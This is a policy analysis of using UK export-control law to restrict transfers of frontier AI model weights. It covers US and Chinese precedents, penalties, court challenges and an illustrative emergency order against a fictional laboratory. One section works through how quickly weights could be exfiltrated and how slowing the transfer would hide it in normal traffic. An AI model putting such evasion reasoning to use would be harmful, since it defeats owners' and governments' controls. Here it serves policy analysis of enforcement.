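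Technology already in the public domain is exempt, so the draft would have little effect on many of China's best-known models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the world's top ten, would be exempt because its weights are available under a permissive licence. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, both larger than two trillion parameters, would also be exempt. The exemption would not cover ERNIE 5.0, which is also above that size but remains closed.

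*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, Xinhua, 2026) reports that when a developer wants to publish a restricted model for the first time, officials would treat the open release as an export but license it automatically, almost as soon as the company reported it. The government would therefore learn about the release in advance and could later intervene by ending automatic licensing.

China's commerce ministry decides whether to control hosted access based on whether restricted technology moves out of China. Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces (which let one company's software use another's model) is exempt. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad requires a licence, although a Chinese company could get one automatically for lower-risk arrangements such as its own overseas cloud.

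The ministry also leaves out "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device, so the controls do not cover all weights that leave China. Officials seem willing to let small models leave the country while controlling the largest ones.

The interim registration rule covers several types of business deals as well as files. An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign control. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, according to 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026).

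荣 connects the draft with Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese officials ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and the deal was over by August. A rule about uploading weights would not necessarily have stopped the sale, because the engineers had already left China and Meta was buying the whole company.

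### What Britain could copy

British ministers could copy entry 4E091 almost exactly, including its computing threshold and worldwide licence requirement. They could also exempt published weights, as both the United States and China have done, because section 8 would make those hard to restrict anyway.

Ministers could use their reporting powers under section 7 to require registration before a transfer, as China did. This would give officials time to object without stopping every transfer in the meantime. Ministers would still have to show that even registration was necessary for research emails.

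America's November 2026 rule offers a simpler way to control hosted access. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies from a group of countries that includes China. Because the bureau controls the chips, it doesn't have to call remote use an export. British ministers could control weights in the same way, by licensing Larkfield's transfer of a model to Virginia on condition that nobody in certain countries could use that copy. This would work only if the weights started in Britain, and the condition would be difficult to enforce if the American parent ignored it.

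British ministers could act almost as fast as Lutnick did, but less privately. His letter became public only because journalists obtained it, whereas a control order is published law that Parliament can reject. End-use notices can be private, but the government can't issue one based only on a general fear of a powerful model.

A British order would also divide customers differently, because the Act depends mainly on location. A French citizen in Leeds could keep using a model that a British citizen in Rome could not. A company can estimate customers' locations from their internet connections, though some customers disguise them. It might therefore be able to keep serving customers in Britain, whereas Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

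American law controls technology abroad in ways that the Act would not allow. The Biden rule extended to some weights that foreign companies produced abroad, and the June order covered onward transfers between foreign countries. British ministers could require an exporter, as a condition of its licence, to promise to restrict onward transfers, but they could not directly bind a foreign recipient.

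Unlike China's registration rule, the Export Control Act does not cover the sale of a company. If a foreign buyer acquired Larkfield AI Limited and left its weights and staff in Britain, the sale itself would transfer no technology. To block it, ministers would have to use the National Security and Investment Act 2021.

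## Could an order be enforced, and could a laboratory overturn it?

HMRC probably could not detect a secret upload of model weights in time to stop it, so an order would depend mainly on people inside the laboratory being afraid to break it. Deliberate evasion can lead to ten years in prison. A laboratory could ask the High Court to quash the order and would have some good arguments, especially if the order covered ordinary research emails. But a judge would be very reluctant to lift a ban on sending weights before deciding the case, because the government could not get the weights back if it won.

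### Offences and penalties

Under the Export Control Order 2008, the ten-year maximum sentence in section 7 of the *Export Control Act 2002* applies only to people who deliberately evade a control. Part 6 of the Order, *Offences, Enforcement and Penalties* (2020), sets lower maximum penalties for other breaches.

| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Transferring controlled technology without a licence, even by mistake | A level 3 fine, which is £1,000 |
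| Breaking the conditions of a licence | Two years in prison |
| Giving false information to get a licence, knowingly or recklessly | Two years in prison |
| Breaching an end-use control after a warning, or with grounds for suspicion, that the technology may be for weapons of mass destruction | Two years in prison |
| Knowingly taking part in a banned transfer, with intent to evade the ban | Ten years in prison |

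The lowest offence requires no proof of intention, so it would cover an engineer who accidentally copied weights to the wrong server. It would also cover a laboratory that was extremely careless with a model worth billions of pounds, and a £1,000 fine would matter little to such a company. Ministers could fill the gap between this offence and the ten-year one by making it a crime to recklessly let weights leave the country, because section 7 limits the length of the sentence but not the kind of offence.

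If ministers inserted a ban on transferring weights into Part 2 of the Order, the £1,000 fine and the ten-year offence would apply automatically. They would still have to amend article 41, which gives HMRC customs powers, including powers to obtain information, over a list of specific controls. In the December 2020 version, the list omits article 10, which controls passing on technology inside the UK for weapons of mass destruction. Unless ministers extended the list, the police would have to investigate transfers inside Britain, such as an engineer handing a drive of weights to a foreign visitor.

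### Inspections, settlements and prosecutions

ECJU inspects companies that hold certain licences and reports every case of non-compliance to HMRC, which decides whether to investigate. The UK government's annual report on export controls gives the 2025 figures.

| Activity in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|
| Compliance checks by ECJU | 383 |
| Warning letters after those checks | 66 |
| Licence suspensions | 2 |
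| Seizures of goods | 172 |
| Unlisted items that officials stopped under end-use controls | 77 |
| Financial settlements with HMRC | 4, for a total of £4,294,409.64 |
| Criminal investigations in progress | 10 |
| Convictions | 0 |

The number of checks rose by 41% in a year. Inspectors visit companies with open licences and companies whose individual licences involve electronic transfers. But they choose from among licence holders, so they might never visit a company that should have applied for a licence and didn't. Mistakes are common even among companies that know about the controls. Of those that ECJU checked for the first time in 2025, 24% were non-compliant, a category that includes sending items to a country the licence did not cover.

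In a settlement, a company pays HMRC and avoids referral to a prosecutor. The four settlements in 2025 averaged just over £1 million, and all followed voluntary disclosures by the exporters. This arrangement works reasonably well for a manufacturer that discovers an old mistake and wants to stay on good terms with ECJU, but a laboratory that had deliberately sent its weights abroad would have little reason to report itself.

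Prosecutions are rare. The report lists only two convictions from 2021 to 2025, both for physical goods. EDM Limited received an £80,000 penalty in 2024 for exporting military training equipment to Qatar, and VWR International Ltd had to pay £660 and costs in 2022 for sending four kilograms of a controlled chemical to Pakistan. Four other criminal cases were awaiting trial. The report does not describe any of the convictions or settlements as involving an electronic transfer of software or technology. HMRC's separate figures on sanctions are similar in scale, with 58 seizures and one settlement of about £1.16 million in 2025–26, according to Osborne Clarke's *Sanctions and export control* (2026).

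### How quickly weights could leave

Suppose Larkfield has a model with a trillion weights and stores each one in a single byte. The file takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second would move it in:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At two bytes per weight, the transfer would take about 27 minutes. Customs officers made their 172 seizures because somebody had to present the goods for export, but a file sent to Virginia does not pass through a customs post. If the sender encrypted it, a person monitoring the cable could not easily tell whether the large stream of data contained weights, a backup or a film archive.

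A thief could make the transfer much less conspicuous by slowing it to a hundredth of the speed. It would then take about 22 hours and might go unnoticed in the laboratory's normal traffic. Transfers of research results are even harder to detect, because a two-page note takes a fraction of a second to send, and an engineer could remember the main idea and explain it after flying to California.

### Policing a large laboratory

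These difficulties are less serious with large laboratories than with exporters in general. Very few companies in Britain hold the weights of the most advanced models, so officials could visit all of them in the first week of an order. The laboratories also have their own reasons to prevent theft of the weights. Their systems can record who opened a file, when, and where the data went, and an order could require the laboratories to keep those records.

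A laboratory would also find it difficult to organise a breach in secret. If Larkfield's American parent told the London office to upload the weights, several people might have to take part, including engineers, security staff and a manager. Any of them who knew about the ban and helped to evade it could face prison. ECJU already addresses its warning letters to company directors, and an order could require Larkfield to tell the government which director was responsible for the weights. That director would probably take legal advice before approving a large transfer, and might well refuse.

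The controls would be weaker if people in California could copy the weights from Slough without help from anyone in London. HMRC cannot arrest someone in California, and the American government might not want to extradite an employee of an American company for bringing a valuable model to the United States. Larkfield's London directors could say they had known nothing about it.

HMRC could therefore investigate a large leak afterwards and might well identify who was responsible. The prospect of being identified would deter many people, but an investigation would not recover the file.

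### Can a court quash an order that Parliament has approved?

A control order is secondary legislation, so unlike an Act of Parliament, it can be quashed by a court even after both Houses have approved it.

A recent case shows both the strength and limits of this power. An order banning the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation took effect in July 2025, after votes in both Houses. The High Court quashed the order in February 2026, but a stay kept the ban in force during the appeal (Court of Appeal, 2026). Five judges reversed the High Court's decision in June, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026).

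According to a summary of the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the lower court had given too little weight to the Home Secretary's judgement of the risk. The appeal judges examined the facts for themselves but allowed her "a wide margin of appreciation" on national security. Larkfield could expect a court to treat the business secretary's assessment of a dangerous model much the same way.

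A court would at least hear Larkfield's challenge, because the Export Control Act does not bar judicial review of what the government puts on the control list. By contrast, in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that the US arms export statute barred it from reviewing the government's decision to list an encryption disk.

### Claimants who wanted more control

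The best-known court cases under the Export Control Act came from people who thought ministers were controlling too little.

Edmund Zagorski, whose lawyers asked for the thiopental control in 2010, sued with Ralph Baze, another American prisoner on death row. They argued that the minister's refusal breached the right to life and the ban on inhuman treatment in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, breached similar principles in English common law, and was irrational. Brick Court Chambers' *Government not legally required to impose export controls on sodium thiopental* (2010) reports that the judge rejected the rights arguments and refused a temporary remedy. The minister then imposed the control voluntarily, before the court could hear the irrationality argument.

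The judge's main reason was that the prisoners were in America and had no connection with British territory. UK Human Rights Blog's *EU fundamental rights do not extend to US death row* (2010) explains that he did not think the Charter gave rights to everyone in the world who might suffer from a European export. A campaign group that wanted ministers to stop Larkfield from exporting a dangerous model would face a similar problem if the likely victims were abroad. Larkfield itself would not have this problem, because an order would restrict what the company could do in London.

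The Court of Appeal held in *Hasan v Secretary of State for Trade & Industry* (2008) that ministers had no duty to routinely publish their reasons for granting military export licences. Hasan, a Palestinian whose olive and almond trees Israeli forces had destroyed in 2005, wanted the government to explain its licences for military exports to Israel. He first claimed that the licences were unlawful, but narrowed his case after the government gave brief reasons for 27 of them. The court reasoned that English law imposes no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions and that Parliament had created other ways to scrutinise licences.

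The ruling does limited damage to Larkfield's position because the court accepted that fairness often requires giving reasons to a person whom a decision directly affects. The court also noted that the export rules at the time provided for written reasons when an applicant was refused a licence. Hasan had only an indirect interest by then, whereas a company that could not send its own model to its parent would have a very direct one. Ministers could still withhold secret intelligence.

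The third case concerned parts for F-35 combat aircraft. In September 2024 the government suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, but exempted parts that went into the aircraft's international supply pool because it feared that stopping them would disrupt the whole F-35 programme and damage NATO. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception. After a four-day hearing, the High Court refused it permission to bring the claim. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *Al-Haq v Secretary Of State for Business and Trade* (2025). The court said it was for the government to decide whether national security should outweigh the government's own concerns about Israel's conduct.

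Al-Haq relied heavily on treaties that Parliament had not made part of domestic law, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that British courts normally have no power to interpret these. Larkfield would rely on section 8 of the Export Control Act, which a British court has to interpret. But wanting fewer controls instead of more would not help Larkfield. The judges gave ministers wide latitude to decide that security required exports to continue, and they would probably give similar latitude to a decision to stop exports on security grounds.

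### Larkfield's best case

Suppose ministers make a twelve-month order over a weekend. It bans Larkfield from sending any model weights or "findings from AI research" abroad, and bans anyone else in its group from moving copies of the weights between foreign countries.

Larkfield would easily win on the last part of the order, because section 2 does not cover copies that the parent's American staff make abroad on the parent's authority. Judges decide what the Act means, and the minister's views on security would not change their answer. But careful drafting would avoid this mistake, and a court could strike out the invalid words and leave the rest of the order in force.

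The ban on findings would be the next weakest part. Larkfield would ask to see what the minister had read before signing, to find out whether the minister had properly considered necessity under section 8 of the *Export Control Act 2002*. In the Palestine Action case, the Home Secretary had unanimous advice from a group of experts and three written submissions over about ten weeks. A business secretary who acted over a weekend might have only a two-page note that covered the weights in detail and barely mentioned research emails.

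The government would reply that section 8 leaves this judgement to the minister, who had very little time. It could also cite reports from the AI Security Institute if the institute had already tested the model. These are good arguments for a ban covering the weights and one dangerous training method, but they are much less convincing for a ban covering every finding from AI research, because Larkfield could easily suggest a narrower one that would have dealt with the same danger.

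A laboratory could argue that ministers had an improper purpose and were really using the ban to stop research in Britain. The government would have a duty to disclose relevant documents, but the argument would probably fail unless those documents showed that the security reason was a pretext.

Larkfield could also rely on the rights to free expression and to property in the European Convention on Human Rights, but these arguments would probably add little. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), a mathematician used free speech to defeat some of the US export rules on encryption code in the District Court for the Northern District of California. A paper explaining a training method is similar to that code as a form of expression, but a secret file of weights is much less so. On property, Larkfield would still own the weights and could use them in Britain. LetterOne, an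 investor forced to sell a British company on national security grounds, lost more than that, yet the Court of Appeal rejected its claim for full compensation in November 2025, according to CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation*. The UK Supreme Court's *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2026) lists a further appeal for hearing on 10 November 2026. The Convention also allows proportionate restrictions on both rights, so the court would return to many of the questions it had already considered under section 8.

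### The argument about notice

The most useful precedent on consultation is the case of Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. In 2009 the Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with the bank because of suspected links to Iran's nuclear programme. vLex's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* explains that the order took effect before Parliament voted on it and would have lapsed unless Parliament approved it within 28 days. The 40-day rule for a twelve-month order is very similar.

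The bank won in the Supreme Court in 2013. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013) reports that the judges divided six to three on the lack of notice and five to four on the substance of the order. The majority thought the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond first and had not justified singling it out when other banks posed a similar risk. Larkfield could make both complaints about an order that named it and left its competitors alone.

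According to a summary of the judgment published by The National Archives, the duty to give notice does not apply if a statute excludes it, or if consultation would be impractical or would defeat the purpose of the measure. The Court of Appeal relied on the first exception in the Palestine Action case, holding that the Terrorism Act 2000 excluded any duty to consult the group. The Export Control Act does not mention consultation, and the Bank Mellat case suggests that a rule allowing ministers to act before Parliament votes does not by itself exclude the duty.

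The government would do better to argue that notice would have defeated the order's purpose. If ministers had told Larkfield on Friday that a ban would start on Monday, anyone who wanted to move the weights could have done so in 13 minutes. This is a very strong reply to a complaint about the first order, but a weaker one once the ban is in force. Ministers could then consult Larkfield without any risk of a last-minute upload, so they would have little excuse for refusing to hear from it before replacing the order or making it permanent.

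They could avoid some of these problems by describing a class of models instead of naming a company. A court would be less likely to require consultation with every laboratory an order might affect, and the laboratories would find it harder to complain about unequal treatment. But if only one model met the description, Larkfield could argue that the order had effectively named the company.

### The first 40 days

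A full challenge could take much longer than 40 days, so Larkfield would ask for interim relief, a temporary remedy while the case continues. The closest example is under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers reverse takeovers. In November 2024 they ordered FTDI Holding, owned by China-based partnerships, to sell its 80.2% share of a British semiconductor business. They feared that chip technology would go to China and that somebody could use the ownership to disrupt critical infrastructure.

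In *FTDI Holding Ltd v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), the High Court refused to suspend the order. The judges asked whether there was a serious case to consider, whether money could compensate either side, and whose interests would suffer more from a temporary remedy. They accepted that money would not fully compensate FTDI Holding for losing a business it valued strategically. But money could not compensate the public at all for damage to national security, and the judges could not call the government's view of the danger irrational.

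The court heard the details of that danger in a closed session. FTDI Holding and its own lawyers could not attend, so independent lawyers called special advocates tested the secret evidence on the company's behalf. Larkfield might face the same procedure if ministers relied on intelligence about foreign spies. It would be better able to answer evidence about the model's abilities, because its engineers would know more about the model than almost anyone in government.

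FTDI Holding applied on 3 December and received the court's answer on 17 January, 45 days later. On the same timetable, both Houses might have voted on Larkfield's order before the court decided whether to suspend it. A judge can act sooner in an emergency, and one held a first hearing in the FTDI case after three days. The government then promised to extend a deadline in its order until the court could consider the evidence properly. If Parliament was about to begin a long recess, the 40 days would take much longer to run out, and Larkfield would have a stronger argument that the court should not wait for Parliament.

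In the FTDI case, the judges thought they could probably finish the whole case before the company had to take any irreversible step towards a sale. Model weights are different because suspending the ban for even an hour could let Larkfield lawfully send the file abroad, and the government might then gain nothing by winning the case. Larkfield could promise to keep the weights in Britain until judgment, but a judge who accepted that promise would have little reason to suspend the ban.

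Interim relief would be more realistic for other parts of the order. A judge could let Larkfield's researchers discuss safety problems with colleagues in Virginia, or preserve a hospital's access to a hosted model until the full hearing. The government might offer to decide urgent licence applications within two days, which would make it harder for Larkfield to show that it needed interim relief. Larkfield would have a better chance if the order was doing serious, irreversible damage, such as preventing engineers from fixing a fault in a system that many people relied on.

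The full High Court case in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) took nearly eight months from the application to the judgment in July. On that timetable, a twelve-month order on Larkfield would have about four months left when the court ruled. FTDI lost. Zar reports in *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime* that the court found a flaw in the government's procedure but did not think it invalidated the order.

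Larkfield could also ignore the order, wait for a prosecution and argue in the criminal court that the order was invalid. The defendants in the Ordtec case made that argument under the 1939 Act and lost it. If Larkfield's directors also lost, they could go to prison, so few of them would choose this over applying to the High Court.

Even if a laboratory won in the High Court, it might still be unable to transfer the weights. The judge could leave the order in place during an appeal, as happened with the ban on Palestine Action. Ministers could also use that time to correct the mistake and sign a new order, which would take effect before the old one ended.

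## What would an emergency order on model weights look like, and what would it achieve?

An emergency order could take effect as soon as a minister signed it and stop a London laboratory from sending an unreleased model abroad. It would achieve most if every copy were still in Britain, but it might keep a similar model from existing abroad for only a few months, because the laboratory's parent company could train one in another country. As of early December 2026, there is no known official UK proposal to put AI models under export control. An invented order for a fictional company, Larkfield AI Limited, can show the choices ministers would face.

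### Emergency powers under discussion

In January 2026 an MP asked how the government could delay or prohibit the release of a model that posed a serious risk of helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government believed in regulating AI at the point of use, and pointed to sector-specific laws. That approach does little about weights, because a developer who posts them online loses control of them before anyone uses them. Hersey (2026) reports in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* that in March the minister thought the AI Security Institute needed no new statutory powers, since the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong.

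By October the government sounded more willing to intervene. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to use "every power at our disposal" and to legislate wherever necessary. The Export Control Act is one of those powers. On the same day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced measures to Parliament. They included wider use of AI to find and fix flaws in government software, and plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, but no export controls.

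Some MPs and peers want stronger powers. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. TechRound reported that 11 MPs supported it. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, recommends powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models.

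The government has also proposed changes to the Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes in more modest terms an amendment of 19 October, which is probably the same clause. The amendment would help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation would follow.

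In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. An export order could partly fill the gap on irreversible releases without waiting for the Bill, because posting weights on a public website is a transfer. It could not shut down computers in the UK, as the proposals from Sobel and Clement-Jones would.

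### The order in plain words

Suppose Larkfield has trained a model, Larkfield-5, in Slough, using 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Early tests suggest that the model can do most of the work of designing and training its successor. No copy has left Britain, but Larkfield plans to upload one to its parent company in Virginia. Ministers make a twelve-month order because they don't have time to gather the evidence for a lasting one.

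| Part of the order | Rule |
|---|---|
| Covered technology | The weights of any AI model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, the weights of any version derived from it, and any substantial part of either |
| Banned without a licence | Sending the weights out of the UK, carrying them out on a device, or publishing them |
| Also banned without a licence | Moving them between foreign countries, if a United Kingdom person makes or controls the move, or giving them to an outsider in the UK who may use them abroad |
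| Exceptions | Weights that are already public, urgent security fixes, approved safety evaluators and certain allied governments |
| Licences | ECJU decides urgent applications within two working days and may attach conditions |
| Records | Each laboratory lists every copy within 72 hours, logs who opens the files and names a director responsible for them |
| Expiry | 9 January 2028 |

The order leaves out research results, so Larkfield's engineers can still email their parent company about how they trained the model. This makes the order much easier to defend under section 8, but lets the parent company start reproducing Larkfield-5 immediately. Ministers could add one particularly important training method to the order if they were prepared to justify that separately.

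### Which models to cover

Ministers could define the covered models by computing power, by test performance, or by name. Four hypothetical models show how much the choice matters.

| Model | Does a 10²⁶ threshold cover it? | Does a research-ability test cover it? | Does naming Larkfield-5 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A small model that Larkfield trained on Larkfield-5's answers, and that passes the test | No | Yes | No |
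| A drug company's protein model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and can't do AI research | Yes | No | No |
| A rival's new model, which took 5 × 10²⁶ operations and which nobody has tested | Yes | Unknown | No |

A laboratory can check the computing threshold from its own records. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a short piece of text. A model with a trillion weights that learns from 20 trillion tokens would therefore be slightly above the threshold:

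6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

A control defined by a test would match ministers' concerns more closely, but nobody would know whether it covered a model until someone had run the test. An engineer could reasonably object to a criminal offence that depends on the results of a test not yet run. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and already tests some models before release, as Narayan told Parliament. But companies give it access voluntarily, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a statutory power to obtain access as another gap.

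An order that named Larkfield-5 would be the easiest to write over a weekend. The American order of June 2026 also named models, and Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that it crossed a threshold by restricting access to named products already on the market. But Larkfield could easily avoid such an order by training the model for one more day and calling it Larkfield-5.1. Naming a single company's model would also help Larkfield argue in court that the government had treated it unequally.

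The illustrative order uses the computing threshold to decide who must apply for a licence, and lets ECJU release a model from control if the institute finds that the model lacks the dangerous ability. This process might delay the drug company by a few days. The words "derived from" cover the small model if they include training on a covered model's answers, as well as compression and further training. The order must also cover parts of a file. Otherwise, someone could send the file in pieces, or send only the differences between Larkfield-5 and an older model that the parent company already has.

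Chicago Policy Review also describes a possible system that gives different countries different versions of the same AI. This could work for hosted access but is riskier for weights because, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, users can remove built-in safeguards by training a model further.

### Which transfers to ban

The order uses section 1 to cover hard drives and section 2 to cover uploads. Its rule on transfers within the UK applies only when the recipient is outside Larkfield, because otherwise Larkfield's engineers might need a licence to pass the file to each other.

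The order treats the computer's location as the destination because ministers fear theft. A British start-up would therefore need a licence to store its weights on a rented server in Iceland. If ministers were worried only about control by a foreign parent company, they could use the recipient's location instead, and the start-up would not need a licence.

The order doesn't cover a model's answers. Larkfield's foreign customers can therefore keep using its hosted models, and the parent's researchers can send work to Larkfield-5 in Slough. They would get much of the model's benefit without having a copy. Ministers might accept this because a later order could try to end that access, but a copy of the weights already sent abroad couldn't be recovered.

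### Four exceptions

Section 8 makes an exception for public weights almost unavoidable, but an exception for anything on a public website would let a disgruntled employee free Larkfield-5 from control by posting it. The order therefore exempts only weights that were public when it took effect and weights that a developer later publishes under a licence. If a leaked copy spread widely, ministers would have to extend the exception.

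The exception for security fixes lets Larkfield send a small change to weights already abroad, such as a fix that stops the model revealing customers' passwords. Larkfield must report the change to ECJU within a day. Without this exception, the order could leave hospitals and banks using a faulty model while officials processed an application. An exception for any "improvement" would be too broad, because it could let the parent receive most of Larkfield-5 as an update to Larkfield-4.

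Safety evaluators can run many tests through hosted access, but they need the weights to study a model's internal calculations or to see whether further training removes its safeguards. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that American rules meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk. It also notes that four leading laboratories disclosed in mid-2025 that their models frequently outperformed human experts in biology. If a Canadian specialist can't examine such a model, Larkfield may miss a danger that the specialist would have recognised. The order lets ECJU approve evaluators in advance, so a company can't obtain the weights just by calling itself an evaluator.

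An order could take its list of allies from the October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper reports that the amendment would limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The list covers 35 foreign countries. The exception in the illustrative order covers only their governments. If it also covered companies, Larkfield Inc. of Delaware would qualify and the planned upload could go ahead.

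The United States might not reciprocate. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) says that the Trump administration had not published its new framework for AI models, and that it was unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### From warning to expiry

The dates in this timetable are invented, but the steps follow the Act and the emergency orders of 2010 and 2011.

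| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Thursday 7 January 2027 | Larkfield warns the AI Security Institute about its test results and mentions the planned upload |
| Friday 8 January | The institute repeats the main tests, the business secretary decides to act, and lawyers start drafting |
| Sunday 10 January, 2 p.m. | The business secretary signs the order, which takes effect immediately, and officials deliver it to Larkfield's directors |
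| Monday 11 January | Ministers lay the order before Parliament |
| Wednesday 13 January, 2 p.m. | Larkfield must have sent officials its list of copies |
| Sunday 28 February | The order lapses at the end of the day unless both Houses have approved it |
| October | Ministers decide whether to replace the order |
| 9 January 2028 | The order expires |

Delivering the order to the directors matters legally because, under the Statutory Instruments Act 1946, a defendant may have a defence if the government had not yet published the order and had not taken reasonable steps to tell the people it affected. Ministers must also write to the Speakers of both Houses, as they did over the Libyan bank notes.

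The deadline for the votes assumes that both Houses take a break from 12 to 21 February, which stops the clock:

22 days in January + 11 before the break + 7 after it = 40 days

The explanatory memorandum would be the government's first public account of its reasons. In its memorandum for the sodium thiopental order, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills included a minister's statement that the order was compatible with human rights, and promised to monitor the order's effects before deciding whether another was needed. For Larkfield-5, monitoring would mean repeating the tests and watching what competitors released. If someone abroad had published an equally capable model by October, ministers would have little reason to continue the control.

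If the danger remained, they could use the year's evidence to make a lasting order under section 5. They would need to bring it into force by 9 January, before the temporary order ended.

### Larkfield's first day

At 2 p.m. on Sunday, Larkfield must find out which of its systems could send the weights abroad.

| Larkfield must stop, unless it has a licence or an exception applies | Larkfield may continue |
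|---|---|
| Uploading Larkfield-5's weights to Virginia | Training and running Larkfield-5 in Slough |
| Backing up the weights to foreign servers | Backing them up to its own servers in Manchester |
| Letting the parent's staff download the weights | Letting the parent's staff send questions to the model |
| Carrying the weights abroad on a laptop | Sending staff abroad without the weights |
| Posting the weights online | Publishing a paper about the model |

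Automatic backups are the most urgent problem. Suppose that Larkfield's weekly backup to Virginia starts at midnight and will include Larkfield-5 for the first time. The backup will break the order, without anyone deciding to, unless an engineer finds the setting and changes it within ten hours.

A grace period would make it easier for Larkfield to comply, but it would also leave time to send the weights abroad, since a one-terabyte file can be transferred in 13 minutes. In June, the US government gave Anthropic only 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Larkfield's task would be easier than Anthropic's because it would only have to control a file, and its customers might not notice a change on Monday morning.

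### What the order would gain

The order's main advantage is that it takes effect before the weights are published or copied. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published on the national security law website Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can help with open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. For British ministers, the best chokepoint is probably a laboratory like Larkfield in the days before it sends its first copy abroad, when only a few people can open the file and officials know who they are.

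How much delay the order caused would depend on who wanted the model. Larkfield's parent would have the training method and could start its own run on Monday. If it had 100,000 chips that each averaged 10¹⁵ operations a second, it could repeat the main training in:

4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 4,000,000 seconds, or about 46 days

With 20,000 such chips, the parent would need about 231 days. A hostile state that had planned to steal the file from Virginia might need much longer, because it would also have to work out the method. The order would therefore delay that state more than the parent, as long as the state couldn't steal a copy in Slough.

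Officials would also learn a lot from licensing, because Larkfield's list would show how many copies exist and each application would show who wanted another and why. 3PB's *AI and Intellectual Property* says that ECJU currently decides case by case how export controls apply to model weights. With an explicit rule, laboratories would at least know when to apply for a licence.

### Copies abroad and foreign models

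One objection is that the order would usually come too late. Larkfield's main data centre is in Virginia, and such a group would probably already have copies of most of its large models there. The order could not retrieve those copies or stop the parent's American staff from using them. The best reply is that ministers should not make the order if a copy is already in Virginia, unless they expect important new versions to be created in London. They would need to know where the copies were before signing, and they might have to rely on Larkfield to tell them.

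Foreign competition is a wider problem for an emergency order. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, a July 2026 commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the American order was difficult to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. An article in Lawfare goes further and calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps a country ahead.

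Restrictions could even help competitors. Just Security, a website on security law, warns that shutting down American development of open-weight models would lead governments, universities and start-ups to build on Chinese ones. In the United States, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare.

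These arguments are strong against a permanent ban on releasing ordinary models, but weaker against a temporary order on a model that is clearly ahead of anything the public can download. If the best open-weight model is six months behind Larkfield-5, the order could give banks and hospitals about six months to repair their software before criminals had an equally capable model. Most of the case for the order would disappear once open-weight models caught up.

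### Laboratories that move

Larkfield's parent would probably respond to the order by training Larkfield-6 in Virginia. Companies might also move work to countries with looser rules and tell governments less. Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* predicts both effects from broad American controls. British ministers would then have fewer weights to control and less information about them.

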